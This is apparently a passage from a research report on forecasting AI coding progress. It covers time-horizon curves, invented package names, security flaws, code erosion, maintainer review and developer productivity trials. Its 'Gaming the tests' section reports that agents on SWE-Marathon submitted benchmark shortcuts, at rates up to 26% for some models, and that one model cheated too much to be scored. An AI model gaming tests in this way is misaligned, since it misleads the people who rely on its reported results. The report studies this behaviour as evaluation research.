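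Falling risk within each task is one explanation, but the risk could also be constant within every task and differ between tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this is possible whenever success follows METR's logistic curve and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In a simplified example, a model that never fails on half of all tasks and has a half-life of about 37 minutes on the other half would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute ones, the same figures as Opus 4.5.

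The two explanations have different practical consequences. If the risk is concentrated at the start of each task, dividing a long job into short ones could increase the risk, because every piece begins with a new high-risk period. If tasks differ in difficulty instead, it is more useful to learn which kinds of work the tool can't do and give those to people.

Running the same task repeatedly can help to separate differences between tasks from a falling risk of failure within each task. The more the tasks differ, the more often two attempts at one task will have the same result. Zhao cites a finding that all attempts had the same result in 83% of METR's model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Zhao's own analysis of five leading models on the original suite is evidence against a falling risk within tasks and suggests that the average risk may even rise.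 That result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and on the newer suite it changes with how METR obtained the human times.

Part of the misfit may also come from the curve itself. METR warns that its 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because one two-parameter curve has to describe success on both short and long tasks. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were strictly better than the real ones.

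Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. The ratio would be 0.29, close to what the half-life model predicts. METR also found that curves with the same steepness for every model predicted unseen tasks better than curves with a separate steepness for each. This suggests that some of the apparent difference between Opus 4.5 and other models was noise.

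An 80% horizon can be defined in more than one way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a random task of that length. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the very hard ones lower the second figure. In the discussion under the post, a METR researcher compared the two definitions using results for what was probably Opus 4.5 on the newer suite. The 80% horizon was about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The second definition is more relevant to someone who gives a tool whatever work comes up next.

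The estimates differ much more at 99%. Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and that the data don't show which is right. Suppose the company with the old billing system wants a tool that completes four-hour tasks 99% of the time, and the forecaster starts from Opus 4.5's original-suite horizon and assumes it doubles every 131 days. The half-life model gives a date of late 2027 for that tool. The logistic curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.5 gives November 2029, and a Weibull could give an even later date. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

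## How fast particular shortcomings have been reduced

A time horizon combines many kinds of success and failure into one number, so it can rise quickly while a particular failing hardly changes. A company worried about one failing, such as insecure code, needs to know how that failing has changed over time. This requires at least two measurements made in the same way, which are hard to find because researchers tend to replace an old test with a harder one instead of repeating it.

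### A checklist from March 2025

Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, listed nine obstacles to automating software work. This is the study behind the MIT article about models struggling with large codebases. It dates from March 2025, before most of today's agents existed, so later evidence can test it. The obstacles were:

- benchmarks that cover too little of the job;
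- using programming tools well;
- working with people, especially when their requests are vague;
- planning the structure of a long project;
- large codebases and long contexts;
- understanding how a whole codebase fits together;
- rare languages and specialised libraries;
- changes between versions of a library;
- problems that are hard for the best human programmers.

Tool use has probably changed the most. In early 2025, according to Gu and colleagues, most AI coding systems didn't invoke the tools that programmers rely on, such as debuggers. By 2026 agents used tools constantly. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Desai, Hu and colleagues gave agents very large projects and recorded a median of 2,347 steps. Between 8% and 13% of the agents' tool calls produced an error, depending on the harness. Gu and colleagues also wanted agents to pick the right tool at the right moment, which these counts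 don't measure.

AI coding tools have made less visible progress on vague requests. Gu and colleagues describe a SWE-bench task that asked for a way to load data from a new file format. The models wrote only the loading code, but an experienced programmer would also have written code to save data in that format, because the two normally come as a pair. A hidden test can catch the omission on a benchmark, but ordinary work often has no such test, so the agent has to guess or ask. Composer's developers found that a model can quickly learn to ask more questions, though in that case it did so to avoid risky edits.

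The record on very hard problems is mixed. In 2023 an AI system called AlphaDev found a record-breaking routine for sorting three to five items. Soon afterwards a person wrote a shorter and faster one by hand, and a conventional search program later beat both. In METR's speedrun experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 improved heavily optimised code by about 1.5%, which suggests that newer models can contribute at this level. However, the two cases are too different to show a rate of progress. The withdrawal of two versions of SWE-bench suggests that the problem with benchmarks has grown.

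### Invented software packages

Most programs depend on packages, which are shared code that programmers download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. This is usually a nuisance, but an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the next person who follows the same advice will download.

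The rate at which coding models name packages that don't exist is unusually well documented. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models from late 2025 and early 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%.

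Commercial models therefore improved little, if at all, while time horizons grew greatly. Churilov's original method, which was closer to the one from 2024, gave rates between 4.6% and 6.1%. The largest correction removed cases where the code was right but the package had a different name from the module it provides. The 2024 figures probably include some false alarms of this kind. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

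The only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 2024 average for open models, though that average included much weaker models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, at least two of which had fewer than 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best open models have caught up with the commercial ones, but small models that people run on their own computers may be about as unreliable as before.

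Help from outside the model can make a larger difference. In the same study, looking up relevant information and adding it to the request cut the average rate to 11.5%. Changing how the model chooses its words was less reliable, and one method raised the rate to 32.3%. These comparisons are approximate because the number of answers varied between methods. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is writing them, which, according to the paper's title, enables zero invented packages.

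Coding agents have a simpler safeguard, because they get an error they can respond to when they try to install a package that doesn't exist. Churilov tested the models without tools, so his rates may overstate the problem for agents. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the install will succeed and a check that the name exists will pass. A safe check must therefore also establish whether the package is trustworthy. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study became real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

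The leading models are now fairly reliable on a single request. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, invented a package in 2.75% of its answers. If its errors were independent, a programmer who made 50 such requests would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one invented name. Rates also vary by language, and the order can change. JavaScript was worse than Python in 2024, but Python was worse for all five models in 2026. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) provides baseline measurements for Rust, which earlier studies had neglected.

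### Security flaws

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues documented security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot. Five years later, in Compagna's test, 82.1% of GPT-6 Astra's results passed the functional checks and 34.1% passed the security checks. The two studies show that the problem persists, but they don't show whether it has shrunk, because an agent building a whole feature has many more chances to introduce a flaw than a tool completing one function.

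Scoring function and security separately matters for any later comparison. If every secure result in Compagna's test also worked, about 42% of the working results were secure. A newer model might write working code more often while the secure share of that code stayed the same. It would then produce a greater number of secure programs but also a greater number of working programs with security flaws, and a company that ships whatever works would be exposed to more of those flaws.

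Part of the problem is old training data. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which models did not use the security features in recent versions of languages such as Java and kept using outdated methods, including insecure ways of generating random numbers. Developers can test for known mistakes like these and train against them. But tests can only partly verify security, because no set of tests can show that every attack will fail.

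### Large codebases and long contexts

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, point out that people often confuse a long context with a long task, which needs many steps, and with long-term memory, which keeps information available between steps or sessions. A larger context doesn't automatically enable a model to complete long tasks or give it long-term memory.

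Several models in SWE-Marathon could take in a million tokens, or about 100,000 lines of code at roughly ten tokens per line. A billing system of several million lines doesn't fit, so the agent has to search for the parts it needs. Gu and colleagues describe one task in which a standard search tool ranked files by how well their words matched the bug report and missed the two files that needed changing. In another task, a model had the right code in its context and still called a function by the wrong name.

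Agents now search repeatedly instead of only once at the start. Stripe's migration meets the weakest definition of "solved", but it isn't a second measurement of the failures Gu and colleagues described.

The agents in SWE-Marathon wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens they used. Nearly all the rest was history that the harness sent to the model again at every step, including old instructions and the output of earlier commands. When this history grows too long, a harness may replace it with a summary. In one harness, none of the 71 attempts that used a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have succeeded. The summaries may have left out something important, or agents that were already stuck may have been more likely to need one.

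### Rare languages and private libraries

Gu and colleagues give a baseline for rare languages. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 83% of a set of short problems in Python and 27% of the same set in D, a much less common language. When a model writes in a rare language, it tends to use grammar and functions from more common ones. There were signs of improvement even then. Google's Gemma 3 used an invalid construction in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 didn't.

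One corrected mistake is weak evidence about the gap as a whole, and newer benchmarks of long projects don't compare Python with D. The comparison would be easy to repeat with current models, but the problems are now old enough that a high score might partly reflect memorization.

Errors with private libraries are harder to fix through training. A company's own billing library may be absent from a model's training data, and many of its functions appear only a few times in the company's code, so the tool has to learn the library from its source code and documentation during the job. Version changes cause a similar problem, because a model may know two versions of a library or language and mix them. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, used Lean 3 syntax when asked for Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs. A compiler or a test catches many of these errors immediately, so an agent that can run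 its code has an advantage over a model that only writes it.

### Gaming the tests

Desai and colleagues checked all 1,300 attempts in SWE-Marathon for cheating, with the help of a model that read the full records. Agents took at least one step towards a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts and submitted work containing a clear one in 10.2%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 shortcuts the audit found, so none of them earned a pass. The audit can't detect cheating that leaves no trace, so the true rates may be higher.

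GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. The harness may also matter, since cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in one harness and 24% in another.

This was a single round of testing, so it can't show a trend. The gap between models suggests that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating, and the Qwen team's monitor cut cheating sharply during training. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than any of these, cheated so much that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for it. Better training can make models less likely to cheat, but greater skill makes more shortcuts available, so a forecaster can't assume that the problem will shrink as models improve.

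### Projects that would take a person weeks

SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, but they are very large. In one, the agent must rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, in a different programming language, and about 3,600 tests check the result. In others, it must build a C compiler or a working imitation of Slack. The designers estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while the agents had 2 to 10 hours.

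Each task comes with a solution written by a person, which shows that the task can be done. Most tasks also give the agent visible tests for checking its work, and hidden tests decide the score. For several of the imitation products, another agent operates the finished program through its interface, and the task's score is the lower of the two results. Before accepting a task, reviewers read records of trial runs to find unclear instructions, and a separate agent looked for ways to cheat.

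Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at every task. None completed more than 30%.

The low scores on SWE-Marathon's long tasks are roughly what a forecaster who trusted the growth in time horizons would have expected, though the human times are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon. Under METR's curve, with a β of 0.6, a model with that horizon would complete about 26% of 40-hour tasks and 5% of 400-hour ones. The strongest models in SWE-Marathon were somewhat newer than Opus 4.6.

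The researchers had a model classify 526 failures from about half of the tasks. In 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Cheating accounted for 15%, stopping too early for 8% and poor checking of its own work for 4%. The model also found some sign of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526, but this is partly to be expected, since an agent that submits faulty work has nearly always failed to notice the fault. Some of the timeouts may be due to the test's design, because agents weren't told how long they had.

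Longer attempts didn't succeed more often on average. Among attempts at the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. Agents often got stuck, and one repeated the same command 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate was 41.9% for attempts with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% for those with the most. A harness could detect such loops and intervene, but that wouldn't necessarily fix their cause.

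### Code that gets worse as it grows

SWE-Marathon gives the agent all its requirements at the start. Real software changes as people ask for more, and an early decision can make a later request easy or very hard to meet. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under these conditions with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet a new request, without the conversation in which it wrote that code.

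In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. The second stage adds two more languages, the third adds searches based on a program's structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it twice. The instructions describe only what the finished program should do, so the agent has to choose the structure.

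A stage counts as fully passed only if the program passes every hidden test for that stage and all the earlier ones. None of the 15 models fully passed every stage of any problem. Because Orlanski and colleagues tested successive models from the same companies under the same rules, their results also show some change over time:

| Model | Stages fully passed | Stages passing the core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
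|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Models from both companies improved on the core tests, which cover only what the request states or shows. Full passes are much rarer because they also require the unstated cases and everything from earlier stages to work. Each stage is worth half a percentage point, so the three Claude models differ by one to three full passes, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's models went from 19 full passes to 29.

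Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function *f* gets a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC is the number of independent routes through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

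Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a CC of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 120, so erosion is 200/320, or 0.63. If an agent adds a feature by putting 10 more routes and 44 more lines into the large function, erosion rises to 0.75. If it writes five more small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.53. Both versions might pass the same tests, but the next programmer would probably prefer the second.

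Agents tended to take the first course. Erosion rose during 77% of their projects, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one project, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of seven options.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it got worse faster. The comparison of speed is rough, because an agent can add a whole feature in one stage, while the human data come from sampled changes to projects that were often already mature. The researchers also based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, which could make agents look worse on verbosity but wouldn't explain the difference in erosion.

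Instructions to avoid bad habits lowered GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, compared with human averages of 0.34 and 0.19. But its rate of full passes also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With these instructions, code on this benchmark started out tidier but usually still deteriorated from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4's code was better at the end than at the start.

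### How small errors and poor structure compound

A long project could be hard simply because it contains more work. If an agent completes each of *n* stages with probability *p*, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole project with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of stages right has at least an even chance of finishing a project of up to 34 stages, and at 99% the limit rises to 68. Halving the error rate doubles the length of project the agent can finish, which is one reason time horizons can grow quickly while the success rate on single steps seems to have hardly moved.

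Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers should work out this ordinary compounding before claiming that long projects pose a special difficulty. Their paper, from July 2026, proposes a method and reports no experiment of its own. The method has three steps:

1. Divide a long task into stages that a program can check, and run the agent on each stage from a suitable starting point.
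2. Multiply the success rates to predict how often the agent should finish the whole task.
3. Run the whole task without interruption and compare the result with the prediction.

They call the difference the horizon residual, and define it as

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs correctly 80% of the time. It should complete all four in about 41% of attempts. If it does so in only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on the separate repairs. A residual of zero would mean that the long task is harder only because it has more opportunities to fail. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better than expected, perhaps because it notices and corrects earlier mistakes.

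A positive residual can have several causes. The agent's earlier changes may have left the code in a bad state, a long history may be distracting the agent, or it may have lost track of the goal. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one thing, for example by clearing the history but keeping the code. The choice of stages also affects the result, because a fresh starting point may include information the agent would otherwise have had to discover. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if they all lead to the same one.

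The closest existing evidence, which Peng and colleagues report from other studies, suggests that agents make their own later work harder. ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs in 100 sequences, compares agents that start each bug from correct code with agents that inherit their own earlier changes. Average success per bug was 58.9% from correct code and 36.5% from inherited code. Nearly half of the later failures with inherited code were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when starting from correct code. On SWE-Milestone, which covers larger steps in seven projects, agents scored around 80% or more when they attempted each step separately, but the best score was 38% when they worked continuously.

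Neither study calculates the full residual, and the drop between separate and continuous scores in SWE-Milestone includes some ordinary compounding. ChainSWE's result is more informative because it compares success on individual bugs. It is also consistent with the *CodeThread* finding that agents do worse when they build on an agent's code than on a person's.

Projects fail much sooner if earlier work lowers the chance of success at later stages. If the agent that starts with a 98% chance lost half a percentage point with each stage because the code was getting harder to change, it would have an even chance of finishing only 13 stages, down from 34. Raising the starting rate to 99% would help less than it did when the chance stayed constant, and keeping the code in good order would help more. A tool that performs well on single tasks can therefore disappoint a team that uses it on the same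 codebase for months, unless somebody regularly cleans up the code.

### Which shortcomings shrank fastest

The table is ordered from the largest recorded change to the cases where the evidence can't show the speed of any change. It uses the four senses of "solved" defined earlier.

| Shortcoming | Change on record | What has helped | Sense of "solved" reached | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
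| Not using programming tools | Large, though without a repeated test | Harnesses and training | Nearly reliable for routine commands | Mostly |
| Invented packages, leading open models | Large: 21.7% on average in 2024, 4.8% for one leading model in 2026 | Probably training | Fairly reliable for one request | Yes |
| Tangled code in growing projects | Mixed: erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 for OpenAI's models and rose from 0.70 to 0.76 for Anthropic's | Instructions, probably training | Sometimes | Partly |
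| Extending a program without breaking it | Small: full passes rose from 9.7% to 14.8% for OpenAI's models and stayed near 9% for Anthropic's | Unclear | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Invented packages, commercial models | Little or none: 5.2% on average in 2024, 3.6% to 5.0% in 2026 | Looking up packages | Fairly reliable for one request | Yes |
| Gaming the tests | Unknown: large differences between models but no trend | Monitors in training, better-protected tests | Reliable avoidance in some models only | Partly |
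| Large codebases | Unknown: some striking successes | Larger contexts, repeated searching | Sometimes | Partly |
| Security flaws | Unknown: the studies use different tasks | Tests for known flaws | Sometimes | Partly |
| Rare languages and private libraries | Unknown: 83% in Python against 27% in D is a baseline | Documentation, compilers | Sometimes | Mostly |

The two largest changes involve things that a program can check easily, as the verifiability argument predicts. Invented packages in commercial models are a clear exception, because looking up a name takes about a second and yet the error rate hardly changed in two years. Churilov suggests that improvements to the training data may have stopped helping. All five models invented the same 104 names, probably because of mistakes in the public text they were all trained on. Developers may also have had little reason to train against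 the problem if agents usually recover from a failed installation.

Extending a program without breaking it is another exception, because progress has been slow even though hidden tests can check most of the work. The reason may be that training usually rewards an agent for finishing one task, before poor structure has caused problems. Training on whole sequences of changes would let the score reflect those problems, but each attempt would take much longer.

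The improvement in the structure of OpenAI's code doesn't fit this pattern, because ordinary tests don't reward good structure. It might be a side effect of better training in general, or the company might have scored structure directly, which is possible because a program can calculate erosion and verbosity. Less erosion doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers would find the code better.

Being able to detect a failure automatically therefore seems to make a quick solution possible, but doesn't guarantee one. To forecast progress on a particular shortcoming, it helps to know whether a program could detect the failure and whether developers have built that check into a model's training or a tool's harness. For example, a harness that checks whether packages exist could improve results for users within weeks, even if the next model invents as many package names as the last.

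## Expert reviews and controlled experiments

A program can count invented package names and measure how complex a function is, but a codebase's maintainers decide whether a change is good enough to keep. Some researchers have asked experienced programmers to review AI-written code that had already passed its tests. Others have run experiments timing programmers with and without AI tools. Both kinds of study are closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks are, but they take so long that the results often describe tools users have already replaced.

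### Working code that isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real issues. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library with 100,000. The projects' programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness attempted the same issues without seeing the tests. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

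METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the original fix on GitHub. They judged that none could be merged, meaning added to the project's official code, without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or similar rules, and one got the core task wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four usable, about a third of the average time the original programmers had spent on an issue.

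Four patches are too few to establish what share of test-passing patches are good enough to merge. If half were, four chosen at random would all fall short about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' own programmers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

### What maintainers accept

In a larger study published in March, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (METR, 2026). Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, all SWE-bench projects. Most of the AI-written patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. They covered 95 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches AI had written.

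Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, and METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches maintainers would accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR summarized that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

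METR's figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks. Maintainers would have accepted its patches on about 23% of tasks before the adjustment and 33% after it. The adjustment is uncertain because, with only 47 human patches, the true baseline could be between about 55% and 81%. The gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate could therefore be 16 to 30 percentage points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

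METR told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests, which helped the models. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example verbose or at odds with the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught many failures of the first two kinds. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict, but when METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue.

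Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests more often than 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more that passed without doing what the task required. Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that area. Models' patches can therefore get much closer to maintainers' standards for a while before the acceptance rate rises.

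### Whether the gap is closing

Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

This trend matters more to a forecaster than the size of the gap today. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests decided what counted as success, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Suppose the test-based horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, it reaches eight hours at the end of November 2026. The date for work that maintainers would accept depends on how fast its own horizon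 grows:

| Doubling time for accepted work | Gap between the horizons | Eight-hour horizon for accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Shrinks | May 2027 |
| 131 days | Stays at about six times | November 2027 |
| 200 days | Grows | December 2028 |

If the ratio stays constant, a forecaster can predict when a model will pass the tests and add about a year. If the gap is shrinking, the delay shortens, and in the first row it disappears after about three years. If the gap is growing, forecasts based on tests get worse the further ahead they go. METR's data fit all three cases. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to measure the horizons well, and METR considers only the difference in level reliable.

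A gap in percentage points can also close just because the benchmark is saturated, even if acceptance is improving no faster than before.

There are still reasons to expect the gap to narrow meaningfully. Developers can easily tell an agent to write documentation or follow formatting rules, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. In its 2025 post, METR suggested that models might be improving on these softer goals about as fast as on core functionality, but from a lower level. It also thought the gap was less likely to be a lasting barrier if AI judges could reward the qualities that tests miss. The Qwen team's attempts suggest that such judges are useful but noisy.

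### METR's 2025 trial

A patch that takes 26 minutes to repair can still save time overall, or it can lose time once writing the request, waiting for the result and reading it are counted. Researchers can find out which with a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who uses the tool or which tasks they use it on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of this kind, using tools from February to June 2025.

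They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that they already contributed to. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. This produced 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.
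3. The developers did the work, typically recording their screens, and made any changes that reviewers asked for.
4. They reported how long each issue had taken, including the changes after review.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Many other studies count lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Listing the issues before the coin flip prevented this problem.

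The trial estimated the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower with AI. The raw averages gave +34%, but the issues on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder. The +19% estimate corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts.

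The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they expected to need 76 minutes, believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at judging which issues would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

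The screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the tools were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The evidence for each cause is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test each one well. Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Many of the developers were new to it, but those who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement during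 their first 30 to 50 hours.

The paper warns against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. It mainly shows that a tool could fix real issues by itself fairly often and still slow down an expert who knew the code.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By its February 2026 update, METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

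| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates for the second trial suggest a speed-up, but their intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting issues that would take AI two hours but take him 20 hours.

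Randomization makes the tasks done with AI comparable to the tasks done without it, but it doesn't make the submitted tasks representative of a developer's work. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half. If all the tasks are equally long, AI saves 35% overall. But if the developer submits only tasks from the first half, METR's trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

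METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data to estimate roughly how much the missing tasks might matter. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the best cases in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the estimate could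 still be too low if many of the missing tasks would have taken ten times as long without AI.

METR calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. In its progress report from the same period, METR went further and said the data suggested that recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be true, but METR based this conclusion on its reasoning about the missing tasks and on conversations with developers, as well as on the measured times.

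### Why other trials found larger gains

Earlier trials mostly found that AI helped. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of GitHub Copilot, programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Becker and colleagues note that participants could see the tests, and that the model had probably been trained on many similar programs.

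Google measured a 21% speed-up in a trial with 96 of its own engineers. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes the trial as a test of three AI features, including code completion, on complex company work.

The largest trial, by Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks on average. However, *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gains were concentrated among junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no speed-up. METR's 2025 result fits that finding much better than it fits the 26% average. The effect also varied by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5%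 to 8.7% at Accenture.

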